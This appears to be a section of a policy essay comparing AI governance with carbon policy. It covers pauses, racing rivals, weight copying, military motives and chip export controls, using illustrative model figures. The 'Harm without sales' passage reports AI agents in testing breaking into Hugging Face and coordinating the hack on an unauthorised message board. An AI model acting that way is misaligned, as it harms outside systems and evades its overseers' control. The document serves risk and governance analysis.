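A tonne of CO2 does about the same damage whether a power station emits it in March or September, so a policy that only delays the emission achieves little. For AI, delay may be the whole purpose of a rule, because researchers can use the extra months to make the next system safer, though the delay may be worthless if they don't.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of using a powerful system, which builds up each month, from the risk of training a stronger one. Suppose the current system carries a 0.1% risk each month and training its successor carries a 5% risk. A six-month delay adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk from the current system. If safety research during the delay halves the risk of training the successor, that risk falls by 2.5 points, and total risk falls by about 1.9. If the research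 produces nothing useful, the delay raises total risk by about 0.6 points.

Timing matters even more when a rival keeps going. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries during the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The follower starts six months behind and races throughout. The table gives the chance of a disaster in either country under two assumptions about what happens when one of them finishes:

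| What the leading country does | If the first to finish ends the danger everywhere | If each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows down to keep its monthly risk under a cap | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

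The monthly cap would cut the leader's risk from 75% to 65% if the leader had no rival. With a rival, the cap raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader near the end, when the leader's systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

None of this is leakage, because the follower races in the same way with or without the cap. In this model, a safety rule can backfire even though the follower doesn't respond to it, whereas a cut in European emissions can't raise global emissions unless foreign producers, such as steelworks, emit more.

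The result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish makes everyone safe, perhaps by using its AI to defend against other systems. Without that assumption, the risk is at least 94% under all five policies. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the order of the policies is more informative than the percentages. Even the order depends partly on an assumption nobody can check.

The 75% figure comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which favors slowing development late rather than early. By then, more capable AI could help with safety research, so each extra month would be more useful. But in Gan's model, this is also when a slowdown gives the rival its best chance to catch up. A leader that wants to slow down late therefore needs to keep enough of its lead until then.

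A lead of six months can pay for a pause of more than six. Suppose the follower is six units of progress behind and gains one unit a month, of which 0.8 comes from copying the leader and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, so it slows down as it approaches. If copying always closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, the time to catch up is

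ln(1 + copying ÷ own research) ÷ fraction of the gap copied each month

In this example, copying initially contributes four times as much as the follower's own research. Copying closes a fraction of the remaining gap each month, 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.133, so the follower needs ln(5) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months, to catch up. If copying and research each contributed half a unit at the start, it would need about 8 months. Gan fitted the full model to the AI Futures Project's guess that a rival would take about a year, so the model offers a possible explanation for that timing but doesn't confirm the guess.

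An AI leader with a one-year lead can pause for a year, but then it has to restart or let its rival overtake it. By contrast, if Europe avoids a million tonnes of carbon emissions this year, a foreign mill's progress next year can't take that benefit away.

Governments may also have less time to correct mistakes in AI rules than in carbon rules. An article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, points out that climate change and AI both pose global and possibly irreversible risks. The worst climate risks are decades away, though, while some AI experts expect catastrophic ones within several years. The EU had years to correct its early oversupply of emissions allowances, but governments might not get the chance to correct a flawed AI rule.

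### Harm without sales

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still testing the agents, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which tests AI systems, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The harm didn't depend on a sale, so a condition that applied only when a company sold a model would not have prevented it.

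*Notes from the other existential risk* recounts that some people dismissed the break-in because OpenAI had switched off the models' guardrails for the test. The lack of guardrails does make the break-in weak evidence about the products customers use. But it is still good evidence about the danger of testing, because evaluators often have to remove the guardrails to find out what a model can do.

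Companies can also use an unreleased model for their own research. To limit this, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them. The project also proposes giving outside risk assessors the same access as employees. A government can impose such rules on companies it can regulate, but a foreign government that controls only its own market has to persuade the company or its regulators to accept them.

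Military programmes are even harder to reach with border measures, since an army that builds AI for its own use needs no foreign customers. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) makes a related objection to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate AI rules and keep advanced chips from adversaries. Ryan argues that inspectors need to see where the risks are, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust, but concedes that this is difficult. Negotiators spent a decade designing inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

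Border charges on carbon miss most emissions, but a tonne from an untraded source does no more damage than any other. A condition on market access for AI could miss the most dangerous systems, because a developer's newest systems exist inside the company before anyone can buy them. Such a condition could cover 95% of the AI services people use and still miss most of the risk.

### Copying

A foreign mill needs ore, energy and furnace time for every tonne of lost steel it replaces, whereas a developer replacing a withdrawn AI model may need only one copy of its weights and enough chips to run it. In the replacement-share formula, copying makes supply very elastic until developers run out of chips.

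Leakage through copying is also harder to reverse. A foreign government that later adopts a carbon price can make a dirty steelworks close or install a cleaner furnace, but one that later regulates AI can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

However, copying also increases the benefit of preventing a dangerous model. If five followers would have copied it, stopping the original prevents six dangerous models, at least until one of the followers trains its own. The AI Futures Project uses this argument to defend slowing American development even if China doesn't agree to slow down, since Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal. How much those companies depend on copying is disputed.

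Better security can make a unilateral rule safer. In Gan's model of two countries, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's progress increases the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to about 15. The leader can then pause for longer without losing its lead, which reduces the risk from 29% to 18% if the first country to finish ends the danger. The aim of carbon policy is almost the opposite, because governments want foreign steelmakers to copy clean furnaces as quickly as possible.

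Copying can weaken the incentive to race. As with clean technology, companies have less reason to invest in research that rivals can copy for free. In Gan's model of three companies, if each published every advance immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying. Development that takes 18 months in a race would then take 69 months.

Real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, so they would still have reasons to hurry. Publication would also help criminals and foreign rivals, the latter of which this model leaves out. The result gives good reason to doubt that copying always speeds up development, but it is weak support for publishing dangerous models.

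### Security motives

In the earlier climate club example, a 3% tariff costing a country $2.4 billion a year was enough to make it join. The same tariff would not change its decision if its government believed that advanced AI gave it a military advantage worth $50 billion a year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

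*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that cooperation on climate gets easier with time. Countries make many small decisions over decades, everyone can see the damage growing, and the benefit of polluting shrinks as the climate gets worse. A race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, may have only one round. Rivals can hide their progress, and the winner may keep its lead. The best reply, also in the essay, is that a country gains nothing by winning if it then loses control of the AI it built.

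How far that reply helps depends on what a country expects its rival to do. Suppose it values an agreement to hold back at 60, a lead over a rival that holds back at 100, an equal position after both have raced at 50, and falling behind at 10. If anyone loses control of their AI, every country gets 0. A country that races alone has a 50% chance of keeping control, and if both race, the chance that neither loses control is 40%. The expected values are:

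| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | 5 |
| Country races | 50 | 20 |

The country would rather hold back if its rival does, but race if its rival races. If officials instead think racing is much safer, with a 90% chance of a safe outcome when the country races alone and 80% when both race, then racing alone is worth 90 and racing together 40, so the country races whatever its rival does. Evidence that AI is hard to control can therefore remove the temptation to race, but not the fear that a rival will race anyway. Easing that fear requires some way to check what the rival is doing.

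The value of 100 for a lead may also be too high. RAND, an American research institute, describes two views of how long an early lead in artificial general intelligence would last. Rivals might catch up by investing and imitating, as they have with other technologies, or the leader might keep its lead permanently. If rivals would catch up within a year, winning is worth much less, and even a government that thinks it can keep control has less reason to take the risk.

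Governments can also change their view of their own interests. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how China refused binding climate targets for years and contributed to the failure of the Copenhagen summit. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined, although it is still by far the largest emitter. Clean energy had become a good business, which probably mattered more than foreign pressure. The closest AI equivalent would be safety methods that also make systems more useful, but these don't help a government that is mainly worried about a rival's army.

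Lost sales can still deter most frontier developers, which are companies, even when they don't deter defence ministries. Against a determined government, withholding chips works better than withholding customers because it limits what the government can do, whatever its motives. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents for stopping dangerous programmes, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions.

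### Few developers and a narrow supply chain

The world has billions of carbon emitters, including almost 900 large steel mills, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that this might make AI the easier problem. A regulator can identify every known frontier developer and contact its chief executive directly.

Keeping the number of AI developers small may itself reduce the risk. In Gan's model of competing companies, the chance of disaster is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four, because each additional rival gives the others more reason to hurry. But with so few developers, each one outside a rule matters more. A steelworks that evades a carbon price hardly affects the climate, while one of five AI developers could account for a fifth of the risk, or most of it.

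The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of carbon. Dozens of countries produce coal, oil or gas. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and three companies dominate the specialised memory those chips need. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for any other country to make state-of-the-art chips if China joined the United States and its allies in controlling this chain. Existing chips also wear out and become obsolete, so the stock outside the agreement would shrink.

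The argument is much weaker without China's participation, because China is trying to build every part of the supply chain itself. Its progress has been slow, and Anthropic argues that democracies still have a substantial lead in compute. Anthropic has an interest in limits on its Chinese competitors, but the same view is common among supporters of export controls.

Better algorithms are a more serious threat to this kind of control. An advanced chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 8,000 chips about a year. The smuggling network mentioned earlier moved roughly 5,000 chips, which could finish the same run in 19 months. If the compute needed for the same ability halves every six months, then two years from now those chips could train an equally capable model in about five weeks.

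Developers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a country with few chips would need many years of research to find algorithms good enough to overcome a coalition's advantage. But the country could catch up much sooner if someone else published or leaked those algorithms. backslashN points out that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, treats publishing algorithms as safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. Inspectors would have to find more clusters as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell.

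An agreement to stop AI development can also become easier to break the longer it lasts. In Gan's model of two countries, both sides keep adding chips during a pause. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, so inspectors would have less time to detect cheating. With Gan's illustrative values, the agreement is worthwhile for about 19 months, after which monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. A carbon agreement may instead become more stable with age, since a country that has replaced its coal plants would have to rebuild them to return to coal.

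Better algorithms weaken chip controls, but how much this matters depends on the danger. If a model only has to reach a fixed level of ability to help someone make a biological weapon, better algorithms will eventually let developers with few chips build one. Chip controls then delay the danger, and governments could use that time to develop vaccines, strengthen computer security and prepare other defences. If the danger comes from having the most powerful AI, chip controls remain useful for longer, because better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips.
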